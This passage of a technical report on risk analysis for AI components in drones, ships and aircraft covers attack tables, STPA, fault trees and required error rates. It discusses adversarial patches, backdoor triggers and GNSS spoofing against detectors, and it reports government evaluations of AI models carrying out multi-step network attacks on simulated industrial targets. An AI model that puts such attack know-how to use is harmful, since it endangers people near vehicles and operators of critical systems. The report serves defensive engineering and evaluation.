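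This conclusion is based on estimates rather than attacks on a ship. The paper does not specify the measures behind each lower rating. If one kind of measure lowers the probability by a step and the other lowers the severity by a step, combining them must produce a lower risk rating than either alone because of how the grid is constructed.

The ratings are also inconsistent. For security measures on the ship, the paper's text gives low × high, as above, but its table gives medium × high, which would mean no improvement. In the drone case, security measures alone have no effect and safety measures alone leave the probability at medium, yet together they lower it to low. The same combination of medium probability, high severity and medium difficulty of recovery gives a criticality with recovery of medium for the ship but high for the satellites. In the published peer reviews, one referee objected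 that it was hard to follow how the matrices were derived and that readers had to trust the authors' account.

The countermeasures in all three cases rely on AI that detects intrusions. The ship's detector is a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences. The paper describes evaluating it on NSL-KDD and CICIDS, two standard collections of network traffic in which each record has a label such as "normal" or the name of an attack. The satellite detector's developers used NSL-KDD and two similar collections. A good score on such data is weak evidence that a detector would recognise an attack on a ship's controls or a satellite link. The paper also does not connect any detector's score to the reduction from medium to low probability.

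### A row for an obstacle detector

Unlike these rows, the table below traces an attack through a model that helps to steer the vehicle. The example is an invented delivery drone that lands in gardens. It uses a camera and neural network to detect obstacles, and its controller stops the descent when they report one. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment.

| Column | Entry |
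|---|---|
| Threat | Someone near the garden who wants to bring the drone down |
| Vulnerability | The model misses some objects with unusual patterns, and the drone has no other obstacle sensor |
| Attack | An adversarial patch on a parasol under the flight path |
| Output failure | Missed object |
| Effect on security | The detector's output is false, but nobody has entered the computer or the radio link |
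| Effect on safety | The drone hits the parasol and falls on a person |
| Probability × severity | Medium × high |
| Difficulty of recovery | High |
| Criticality | High |
| Developer's measures | Add a distance sensor that does not use the camera, slow the descent and fit rotor guards |
| Regulator's measures | Require tests with adversarial inputs |
| Operator's measures | Choose landing places that strangers cannot reach |
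| User's measures | Keep people and objects away from the landing place |

The "output failure" entry, an addition to the SISMECA format, separates what the attack does to the AI component from what the component then does to the drone. The safety entries would be the same if glare, rather than an attack, hid the parasol, so an analyst can reuse them in the FMECA.

The probability is medium because a landing drone comes close enough for a printed patch to work, but the attacker still has to produce a pattern that stays effective while the camera moves. Recovery is difficult because an injury cannot be undone.

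An intrusion detector like those in the three published cases would not detect this attack, because the attacker sends no message and logs in to no computer, and the network traffic looks normal. Veprytska and Kharchenko, who use IMECA for drones that search for mines, recommend other measures against attacks on the AI itself: training on adversarial inputs, strict verification, monitoring and partial human control. Adversarial training alone would hardly justify a lower rating, because researchers have broken so many published defences. A distance sensor is a better reason to reduce the probability to low, because the printed pattern does not affect it. The slower descent and the rotor guards could lower the severity to medium. As with the ship, the drone's risk becomes low only with both changes.

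However, the new sensor creates a problem in another row. If the controller stops whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can fool either one to keep the drone hovering until its battery runs low. *Safety and security co-analysis in transport systems* (Fan and Yang, 2022) describes a similar conflict on American railways. One operator's policy limited trains to three wagons of toxic cargo, kept their speed below 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) and required five days to approve a shipment. These rules made an accident less dangerous, but they also gave an attacker a slow target and five days to prepare. Analysts should therefore check each countermeasure against every row of the table, including those it was not meant to improve.

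### Multiplying ranks

Ratings of low, medium and high show order but not the distance between levels. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that ratings on such a scale can be compared but not added or multiplied. Replacing the words with 1, 2 and 3 does not change this, because the numbers are only labels. A probability rated 2 may in practice be a hundred times as large as one rated 1, rather than twice as large.

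Suppose that "low" covers probabilities below 1 in 100 per year. One attack has a probability of 1 in 150, rated low, and would cost $90 million, rated high. Another has a probability of 1 in 20 and would cost $2 million, both rated medium. Multiplying the ranks gives 1 × 3 = 3 for the first attack and 2 × 2 = 4 for the second, so the second seems more urgent, even though its expected yearly loss is $100,000 and the first attack's is $600,000.

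Krisper retells a well-known example of the same error, based on a US military standard. One tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first tank is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first tank loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

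The detection score in FMECA can distort the ranking further. A failure that could kill someone, with severity 10, probability 2 and detection 2, has an RPN of 40, while a nuisance with severity 4, probability 5 and detection 5 has one of 100. Being able to detect a hazard does not make it less severe, as Krisper points out, and it helps a vehicle only if there is still time to act.

The fuel example comes from Tony Cox, who made the best-known case against risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (e.g. less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can end up in the same cell, and two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. When severe events are rare and mild ones frequent, he writes, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions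 than chance would.

That condition matters for vehicles. Aviation rules require severe failures to be rarer than mild ones, so a well-designed aircraft has the pattern that Cox warns about. Attacks may not follow this pattern, since an attacker may choose a target because the damage would be severe.

Some of these faults come from careless construction. According to JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, most of the papers in one survey of the oil industry coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Analysts can avoid this by giving each band numerical limits and checking the colours against them. They still have to estimate how likely an attack is, though, and Fan and Yang note that estimates of security risks are more uncertain than those of safety risks because an attack depends on somebody's decision.

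### Attacks that need more than one row

In the published case, the attacker jams the drone and then spoofs it, aiming to control where it lands. The IMECA table lists jamming and spoofing in separate rows. The SISMECA table includes only the jamming, and gives its safety effect as damage by an uncontrolled drone. Reading the rows one at a time would therefore not reveal the attacker's plan.

Two of the paper's authors have since written about this weakness in FMECA. Babeshko, Kharchenko and Leontiiev (2025), in *Method for Enhancing FMECA (XMECA) Safety Assessment Procedures*, explain that the classic method considers only single failures of individual components. If component *i* has *m<sub>i</sub>* ways to fail, the table has

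$$N = m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n$$

rows. A table with 50 rows has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, which is too many for analysts to discuss one by one. Leaving them all out makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

Attacks make this omission more serious. If two faults are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 100, both occur together 1 time in 10,000. An attacker who needs both effects will cause both, so the probability of the pair may be close to that of the attack, perhaps 1 in 100. Babeshko and colleagues asked experts to rate 22 possible errors in an analysis, and underestimating how many failures occur together received the lowest risk score, 2.08. That judgement may be reasonable for hardware, but it is hard to defend for deliberate attacks. The score is the average probability rating, 1.6, multiplied by the average severity rating, 1.3, so a method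 intended to repair FMECA uses the same arithmetic that Krisper criticises.

Veprytska and Kharchenko also list combined attacks, simultaneous or sequential, as a subject for further research. They suggest attack graphs, which show how one step makes the next possible. In *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel*, Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues propose a related tool for cars, the attack-fault tree. It starts with a hazard and branches into the attacks and faults that could cause it, joined by "and" where several have to happen together and by "or" where one is enough. For the surveillance drone, the hazard "lands where the attacker wants" would need both "contact lost" and "false position accepted". Either jamming or a broken antenna could cause the loss of contact. Drawing a tree for every hazard takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to draw them only for the hazards with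 the most severe effects.

### Likelihood ratings grow old

The probability of a successful attack can rise without any change to the vehicle, because attackers get better tools, whereas a bearing's failure rate stays roughly the same as long as its design and use do not change. In every row of the three cases, the threat is "activities of hacker centres", with a probability rated low or medium in 2023.

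AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how well AI systems carry out network attacks on their own. One of its simulated targets, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps through a corporate network. Another, "Cooling Tower", requires seven steps to attack an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower" in AISI's April 2026 tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, and that no model had yet succeeded.

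That finding was soon out of date. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The developer had not released a new model in between. An analyst who rated an attack on a ship's shore controls as unlikely in April, because AI systems could not manage one, would have had to revise the rating within weeks.

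The tests are easier than a real attack because the networks are small, the AI system starts with access to them, and, as AISI explained in July, there are no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. A shore control centre with a competent security team is therefore a harder target than "Cooling Tower". ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI also warns against reading any single result as a precise measure of capability.

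Not every attacker can use the best systems, because their developers control access to them, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability. By July 2026, AISI found that the gap had narrowed, but it cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the latest advances. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports that caution, since it found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models both at developing exploits and in attacking "The Last Ones".

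Ratings become outdated fastest when they are low because an attack requires rare skill or weeks of work on a network. Better hacking software changes the ratings for GPS jamming and for a patch on a parasol much less, because jamming requires a transmitter within range and somebody has to put the patch there. Severity ratings hardly change over time, since a ship that obeys malicious commands is as dangerous in 2026 as it was in 2023.

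Illiashenko and colleagues anticipated changes of this kind. They call for constant reassessment of threats and limited their roadmap to three years, which have now passed. Analysts can make reassessment easier by writing the date and the reason next to each probability rating. If a rating reads "Low, because no available tool can complete this attack", a later analyst knows to check whether such a tool now exists.

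### What the tables are good for

Defenders of these tables can reply that they are meant for quickly sorting a long list of attacks and deciding who deals with each, and that nobody should use them to calculate a risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a way to compare different kinds of loss and pick out the most significant ones. Even Cox does not call for a ban, but recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind a matrix. Krisper goes further and would replace matrices with numerical estimates that include their uncertainty.

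The reply is convincing for the columns written in words. To write down the chain from vulnerability to safety effect, analysts have to explain how an attack would endanger someone, and the obstacle detector's row shows how much this can reveal before anyone assigns a rating. The column of responsible parties is also useful, because if the only effective measure is a fence around the landing place, the developer cannot provide it and the operator needs to know before the first delivery.

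The reply is weaker for the ratings, because ranking a dangerous attack last also does harm. Analysts can limit that harm by giving a fuller analysis to any attack that could cause death or the loss of the vehicle, whatever its probability rating. For the satellite network, this would include firmware tampering, which has a low probability but can permanently disable a satellite. The fuller analysis can use fault trees, numerical safety targets or STPA, which identifies unsafe commands in a control loop and can reveal hazards that arise without an attack or a broken part.

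## Tracing a hazard downward through the control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with an accident that must not happen and works down to the commands that could cause it, whereas an attack table starts with a weakness and works up to the vehicle. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the method and argued for it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen because a part broke, but also because a working controller gave the wrong command for the circumstances or gave none when the vehicle needed one.

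### The four steps

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) used STPA to study electric air taxis. The CAA's *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations* describes the method in four steps.

Analysts first list the losses that the people involved will not accept, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. They then name the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as two aircraft flying too close together. They also draw a boundary around the parts of the system that the designers can change.

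In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends commands down to the thing it controls and receives feedback from it. A controller also holds a picture of the current situation, known in STPA as its process model or belief. For a pilot, this is what they think the aircraft is doing, and for software, it is a set of stored values, such as the height and position of nearby aircraft. "Belief" is the safer term here, because "process model" could be confused with the trained model. Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw, such as a controller that never receives the feedback it needs.

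The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it wrongly, give it too early or too late, continue it too long or stop it too soon. They have to state the circumstances that make it dangerous, because designers would not include a command that was always dangerous.

Finally, analysts look for scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. They ask what false belief would make the command seem right, and where that belief came from. They also ask why a correct command might have no effect. In one of the CAA's examples, a pilot stops climbing too soon, believing that the aircraft has reached its assigned altitude. The designers included no feedback to confirm the altitude, so the remedy is to add it.

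### A drone that has to avoid other aircraft

Suppose the invented delivery drone from the previous section is flying to a garden. Its detect-and-avoid function watches for other aircraft in place of a pilot. A neural network reports aircraft in the camera images, and a radio receiver picks up the positions that some aircraft broadcast. An avoidance program combines both sources into a list of nearby traffic and, if necessary, commands the autopilot to climb, descend or turn.

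The loss is a fatal collision, and the hazard is that the drone passes within 30 metres of another aircraft. The avoidance program is the controller, the traffic list is its model of nearby traffic, and the AI component provides part of the feedback. The command to avoid another aircraft can be unsafe in four ways.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The program commands no manoeuvre while another aircraft is on a collision course |
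| Wrongly given | The program commands a turn in a clear sky, and the drone flies towards a crane |
| Mistimed | The program commands a climb when the other aircraft is only three seconds away |
| Held too long or too short | The program ends a turn before the other aircraft has passed |

In the first case, the program gives no command because its traffic list wrongly shows nothing on a collision course. The error can have natural or hostile causes.

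| Source of the false belief | Natural cause | Hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| The AI component misses the aircraft | Haze, low sun or an unfamiliar type of aircraft | An adversarial pattern or backdoor trigger on the aircraft |
| The receiver reports nothing | The aircraft has no transmitter | Jamming |
| The broadcast position is wrong | A navigation fault in the other aircraft | False or repeated messages |
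| The drone's own position is wrong | Buildings reflect the satellite signals | GNSS spoofing |
| The list is out of date | An overheated processor | A flood of messages |

Several of these causes share the same design flaw. The program treats "nothing detected" as "nothing there". The designers could add a third value, "unknown", for times when haze obscures the camera's view or the receiver picks up only noise. The drone could then slow down or land. It would need a run-time monitor to set that value (see "Limiting what a wrong AI output can do").

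A drone is easier to analyse if it keeps a separate traffic list, even if the list doesn't make it fly any better. If a trained model instead chooses the manoeuvre directly from the camera image, analysts can still list the unsafe commands, but they have no traffic list to check for the errors that could cause them.

### A near miss with no broken part

Suppose the drone is cruising at 110 metres, and a height limiter stops it from climbing above 120 metres. A helicopter approaches at the same height. The neural network detects it at the required distance, and the avoidance program immediately commands a climb to 150 metres, which would leave a gap of 40 metres. The limiter stops the climb at 120 metres, as its specification requires, and the helicopter passes 10 metres below the drone.

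Every part has met its specification. The designers of the avoidance program assumed that the drone could always climb, and the designers of the limiter assumed that it would never need to climb any higher. A table of component failures would probably miss this hazard, because each row starts with a component failing. Analysts using STPA can find it in the control structure, where two controllers send conflicting commands to the same motors. They can also find it in the last step, when they ask what could stop a correct command from taking effect.

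A more accurate neural network would not help. The designers could give the avoidance program the height limit, so that it turns or descends instead of climbing above it. They could also let the drone exceed the limit in an emergency, but an attacker could then use fake traffic messages to make it climb into the path of real aircraft.

### Adding an adversary

STPA-Sec extends the method to security by allowing an adversary to cause the scenarios. The hazards and unsafe commands can stay the same, but analysts can no longer dismiss a scenario for requiring an unlikely coincidence. For example, the drone overlooks an aircraft only if the camera misses it and the receiver reports nothing. An attacker can wait for a day when haze hides the aircraft from the camera, and then has to defeat only the receiver.

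*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applies STPA-Sec to a ship's ballast control, which moves water between tanks to keep the ship stable. It attributes cyber risks to incomplete design requirements. The remedy is to change the design so that the vulnerable behaviour becomes less likely or impossible. The drone's "unknown" value is one such change. It protects against a receiver that stops sending data, whether the cause is a jammer, a broken antenna or an unforeseen attack.

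But STPA-Sec does not cover how someone could make a neural network miss an aircraft, so analysts need a catalogue of attacks, such as the NIST taxonomy. They may also overlook attacks that leave every command unchanged, such as model theft, unless their list of losses includes the theft of secrets.

Ordinary STPA can uncover attacks too. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the CAA's study, lists jamming as one reason an air traffic controller's correct clearance might reach a pilot in the wrong form. With STPA-Sec, analysts search for such causes systematically, so finding them depends less on whether someone happens to think of jamming.

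### The CAA's air taxi study

An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, and companies plan to use it as an air taxi. Researchers at WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, did the analysis for the CAA. They modelled flights from London Heliport to Silverstone on the day of the British Grand Prix, when helicopter traffic is about as heavy as they expect normal air taxi traffic to be. Their five control structures cover everything from licensing to landing, and include the CAA itself, the air traffic service NATS, the landing sites, the aircraft operator and the pilot.

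| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 317 |
| Unsafe control actions analysed for causes | 110 |
| Causes | 377 |
| Proposed mitigations | 432 |
| Distinct high-priority mitigations | 124 |
| High-priority mitigations missing from current rules and procedures | 56 |

Of the 56 gaps, 29 concern the operators of landing sites, 17 the CAA, 8 NATS and 2 the aircraft operators. Almost half (27) also apply to helicopters flying today. One gap comes from a scenario in which NATS clears an air taxi to continue towards an aircraft that has left its planned route, and neither the controller nor the crew knows about the deviation. The researchers recommend an automatic alert when an aircraft's position, height or speed is not as expected.

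An earlier phase of the study, which covered only helicopters, found that the participants already knew about some of the unsafe actions but had done nothing about them. While helicopters waited for clearance into the temporary restricted airspace at Silverstone, the only safeguard the rules required was for pilots to see and avoid each other.

The study shows how STPA handles a large network of organisations, but it does not test the method on AI. It assumes a pilot on board and no autonomous flight, and treats the aircraft as a black box. The researchers did not look for the causes of 207 of the 317 unsafe actions. Elizebeth and colleagues acknowledge that in some reviews a single person represented a whole organisation, and that experts often gave the same unsafe action very different scores. The researchers accounted for this disagreement with random simulations, which can show how much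 it affects the ranking but not which expert is right.

The ranking method, which *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) describes separately, would also need changes before anyone used it for a drone. In the CAA's study, each controller has a weight based on its place in the hierarchy, from 8 for the regulator to 1 for the pilot. The priority of a mitigation depends partly on this weight multiplied by the experts' score. The weighting is reasonable for an entire industry, because one bad rule can affect every operator. For a single drone, however, it would give the lowest weight to the avoidance program, the controller closest to the collision. The method also multiplies ranks, a practice Krisper criticises in risk matrices.

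### Autonomous ships

Autonomous ships are too new to have a long accident record. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) calls STPA one of the most promising methods for them because it does not need large amounts of past safety data.

STPA-SynSS, a version of the method that analyses safety and security together, comes from *A System-Theoretic Approach to Safety and Security Co-Analysis of Autonomous Ships*. This is one of several maritime papers that the 2023 survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* cites. Separate safety and security teams might each find only some of the causes of a false belief like the drone's.

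*Addressing Systemic Risks in Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Nakashima, Kureta and Khastgir, 2025) combines STPA with the operating domain. The two fit together because every unsafe control action includes the circumstances that make it unsafe, and the operating domain specifies which circumstances the ship may operate in. Suppose a ship holds its course towards a fishing boat because heavy rain has hidden the boat from the camera. If heavy rain is inside the operating domain, the designers have to make the ship safe in it, perhaps by adding radar. If it is outside, the ship still has to recognise heavy rain and respond safely when it starts during a voyage. Without the operating domain, analysts can list many dangerous situations and still not know which ones the design has to handle.

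### STPA and tables of component failures

Failure tables work from the bottom up, so they are good for finding the effects of a seized motor or a worn connector. STPA works from the top down and is better for finding missing feedback, conflicting commands and bad timing. Analysts can also start STPA before designers have chosen any components, when changes are still easy to make.

WMG's researchers make stronger claims in their report for the CAA. They write that in all the comparisons they cite, STPA found every cause the older methods found and many more. In some cases, they add, analysts who did not know about a past accident found its root cause only with STPA. They also describe STPA as significantly cheaper.

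The evidence supports only some of this. Elizebeth and colleagues cite Sulaman and colleagues (2019), who compared the two methods on a forward collision avoidance system. STPA found more software errors, but the failure table found more component failures. One of the comparisons that favour STPA, on an electronic braking system, has the same lead author as the air taxi paper. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) evaluated STPA with experts from aviation authorities and concluded that it fills important gaps in current practice, but Thomas co-wrote the method's handbook. These findings may still be correct, but comparisons by analysts with no stake in either method would be more convincing.

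Counting the hazards each method finds is also weak evidence, because analysts can split one hazard into three and nobody has a complete list to check against. Tests on past accidents are better because the answer is already known. The examples WMG's researchers mention are therefore the best support for STPA, although the phrase "in certain cases" doesn't specify how often STPA succeeded.

The claim about effort is the least convincing. According to Warwick's *UK Study Identifies Regulatory Gaps For eVTOL Integration*, the CAA's study took 18 months, even though it treated the aircraft as a black box. The CAA report criticises failure tables for producing too many results for complex systems, yet the study needed a new ranking method to handle its own 432 mitigations.

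Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe STPA as systematic but tedious, and say the tedium limits its use. They built a tool in which a language model drafts the analysis. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill it in or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. This reduces the work of writing the list, but engineers still have to check it. Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist or produce requirements too vague to test.

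Fan and Yang reviewed 58 papers on the joint analysis of safety and security in transport, and they recommend combining the top-down and bottom-up approaches. For an AI component, analysts can connect the two approaches at the component's output. In the drone example, they use STPA to trace the collision down to "the AI component misses the aircraft". They then trace up to the same failure from a backdoor, using an attack table, and from a dirty lens, using a failure table. A shared list of output failures lets them join the results and look for failures that only one method found.

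Neither STPA nor STPA-Sec provides probabilities. Unlike a worn bearing, a feedback signal missing from the design has no failure rate, because it is absent from every vehicle on every flight. How often its absence causes harm depends on how often the vehicle meets circumstances in which the signal matters, which STPA does not measure. The only disadvantage of STPA that the CAA report lists is its lack of a standard way to include numbers.

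Some researchers add the numbers with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes that records how the probability of each depends on the others. Suppose the drone's camera misses one aircraft in 50, and one aircraft in 20 has no working transmitter. If these problems were independent, the drone would overlook one aircraft in 1,000. But small gliders are hard to see and may also have no transmitter. If a quarter of the aircraft that the camera misses are also silent, the drone overlooks one in 200:

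$$\Pr(\text{missed and silent}) = \Pr(\text{missed}) \times \Pr(\text{silent} \mid \text{missed}) = \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{200}$$

*A risk assessment of an autonomous navigation system* combines STPA with a Bayesian network in this way for a ship. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* does the same for autonomous ship software and adds a failure table to cover faults inside the programs. STPA helps analysts decide which causes to include in the network, but they need test results, traffic records or expert estimates for the probabilities.

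## From a safety target to a required error rate

STPA can show that missing an object is dangerous, but someone who trains a detector also needs to know how often it may miss one. For the emergency braking system on the taxiing aircraft, Pai starts with the safety target for the alert and derives a permitted miss rate per image and a minimum number of test images.

### Dividing the target with a fault tree

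A fault tree starts with a hazard and branches into its possible causes, joined by the same "and" and "or" gates as an attack-fault tree. For two causes A and B that are unlikely and independent,

$$\Pr(A \text{ or } B) \approx \Pr(A) + \Pr(B), \qquad \Pr(A \text{ and } B) = \Pr(A) \times \Pr(B)$$

If each cause has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the "or" gate gives 1 in 5,000 and the "and" gate gives 1 in 100 million. Engineers can work up the tree to check that the parts are good enough, or down it to divide the safety target among them.

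In Pai's tree, the hazard is that the alert malfunctions, either sounding when there is no restricted area ahead or staying silent when there is one. A fault in any one of the cockpit warning system, the braking controller, other hardware or the AI component's output is enough to cause this, because the system is a single chain without a backup.

Aviation's recommended practice includes only hardware failures in fault trees. Pai also includes the AI component's wrong answers, because a fixed model, like hardware, has a probability of failure.

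The hazard ranks as minor, so its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over the four-hour flight that Pai assumes. Signs that the AI component misses may account for a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000. Pai calls this a limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it a limit per sign, so "operation" below means one approach to one sign.

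These budgets come from an earlier version of the case in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which presented it as an example of how to adapt safety assessment to machine learning. Pai keeps the numbers but corrects the tree, because an alert can be missing even when all the equipment works, if the network did not recognise the sign. The earlier tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, as if some equipment had stopped working.

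### Six detections in twelve images

The component judges twelve images together and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in one image. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

$$\Pr(T=0) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\, (1-p)^{12-i}$$

*T* is the component's answer, which is 1 if it confirms the sign and 0 if it does not. The number of misses is *i*, and the sum runs over every number of misses that causes a failure, from seven to twelve. The factor *p<sup>i</sup>* is the probability that *i* particular images are all misses, and (1 − *p*)<sup>12−*i*</sup> is the probability that the remaining images are all detections. The bracketed term counts the ways to choose which *i* of the twelve images are misses, for example 792 ways when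 *i* is seven.

The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1. At that rate, the probability of seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and adding the probabilities of eight or more misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten could therefore be part of a component that fails once in 20,000 operations.

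The threshold of six is a choice, and the same formula would permit a miss rate of about 0.17 with a threshold of five and about 0.08 with seven. The calculation leaves out the extra false alarms that a low threshold causes, because Pai considers only scenes that contain a sign and nothing resembling one. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution to choose a threshold of five and a miss rate of up to 0.19. Pai finds their justification weak. The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events with no fixed maximum, but a count over twelve images cannot exceed twelve. In the binomial formula above, their two values give a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

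Pai also limits the share of misses in any set of twelve images to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. A network that exactly meets the required miss rate would still exceed this limit by chance in about one operation in nine, so the limit would work better as a warning that conditions are getting worse than as a pass mark.

### How many test images

Testers can only estimate the miss rate, by running the network on a sample of images and counting the misses. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the estimate is far from the truth:

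$$\Pr\big(|R - \hat{R}| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

*R* is the true miss rate in service, *R̂* is the rate in the test, *N* is the number of test images and *t* is the largest error the testers will tolerate. The constant *e* is about 2.718. If they accept a probability *α* of exceeding that error, they need

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. Pai accepts a probability of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.012, which is half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1. The sample size is then 7.601 ÷ 0.000288, or at least 26,393 images. If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of them, the developers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 11.2 percent, which leaves a margin below the maximum of 12.4.

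The inequality holds for any distribution of images, but that generality requires a large sample. The usual normal approximation would require only about 6,800. Halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample size.

The samples also have to be independent. Twelve successive frames from one approach are nearly the same picture, so 2,200 approaches with twelve frames each would not adequately replace 26,393 separate approaches. The samples must also represent the conditions in service. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) trained a related detector on flight simulator images, and it reached an average precision of 100 percent on their test set. More images from the same simulator would make that score more precise but would not show how well the detector performs with rain on a real lens.

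### When misses come together

Pai accepts that the misses within one approach are not independent, because successive images look alike. In the worst case, the network misses either all twelve images or none. With a miss rate of 0.1, the component then fails in a tenth of all operations, which is 500 times the target.

A less extreme case can also exceed the target failure rate. Suppose that low sun affects one approach in a hundred and makes the network miss half of the images, while its miss rate on all other approaches is 0.096. The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the network meets its requirement. But the component fails in about 39 percent of the approaches into the sun. Averaged over all operations, those failures give a rate of 0.0039, almost 20 times the target.

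Pai defends the assumption of independence on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements. To verify them, developers have to test the component on realistic sequences, in which the images do depend on one another. This answers the objection if developers test whole sequences against the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If they check only the miss rate per image, they will approve the detector that fails in low sun.

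Testing whole sequences takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that the component fails in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of operations, testers need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. For a catastrophic hazard with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the same calculation gives three billion flight hours without a failure.

The assumption of independence matters even more when the target is strict. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, the assurance level rises with the detector's role, from D if it only informs the pilots to C if it can trigger a warning or automatic braking, and to A or B if the aircraft taxis by itself. A detector in a pilotless aircraft would also need a stricter target. Under the binomial formula, a target a hundred times as strict would lower the permitted miss rate only from 0.124 to about 0.06, because the formula treats seven misses as independent and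 multiplies their probabilities. If the misses always came together, the permitted rate would be 0.000002.

### The same calculation under attack

Pai assumes that the camera captures the scene faithfully and that pre-processing adds nothing unwanted to the images, such as adversarial changes. The derivation therefore does not cover attacks. The same formula can be used to estimate their effect, but the calculations below are new and not Pai's.

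Suppose that an attacker interferes with a share *a* of all operations. In those, the component fails with probability *F*<sub>a</sub>. In the others, it fails with the usual probability *F*<sub>0</sub> of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The target holds if

$$a\,F_a + (1-a)\,F_0 \le 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

| Miss rate per image during the attack | Probability that the component fails | Largest share of operations that can be under attack |
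|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0039 | 1 in 26 |
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 1 in 260 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 in 6,700 |

An attack that doubles the miss rate makes the component fail almost 80 times as often, because the failure probability changes steeply with the miss rate, which is also why the requirement was easy to meet. An attack that hides the sign in only half the images causes the component to miss the target unless fewer than about 1 operation in 2,600 is attacked. These figures assume that misses within an attacked approach are independent. If the misses occur together, the failure probability in the third row rises from 0.39 to 0.5.

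No experiment on this detector has measured such miss rates. The aircraft takes its twelve images between about 85 and 66 metres from the sign, and in RAND's tests with a Jeep, the camera could not resolve a printed pattern beyond about 30 metres. An adversarial patch might therefore have little effect at these distances. But hanging a sheet over the sign raises the miss rate to 1 and requires no knowledge of the network. The pilots would not see the sign either, so they would get no alert when they needed one.

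The target is also an average over the fleet, which can hide a local problem. If the fleet makes a million approaches a year, the third row allows about 390 of them to be under attack. A poster next to one busy taxiway could reach that limit in a day or two. The fleet's average might look acceptable for the rest of the year, even though the system failed on more than a third of the approaches to that sign on those days.

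### Why random tests do not bound an attacker

Hoeffding's inequality relates the error rate in a test to the future error rate only if future images come from the same source as the test images, and an attacker changes that source. Suppose one natural image in a million contains a pattern that makes the network miss the sign. A random sample of 26,393 images then has only a 2.6 percent chance of including such an image, so the test will probably not reveal the problem, even though an attacker could put the pattern next to every sign.

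The mathematical difference is between an average and a maximum. Random testing estimates the first of these two quantities, while the second concerns an attacker who can add any change *δ* up to size *ε*:

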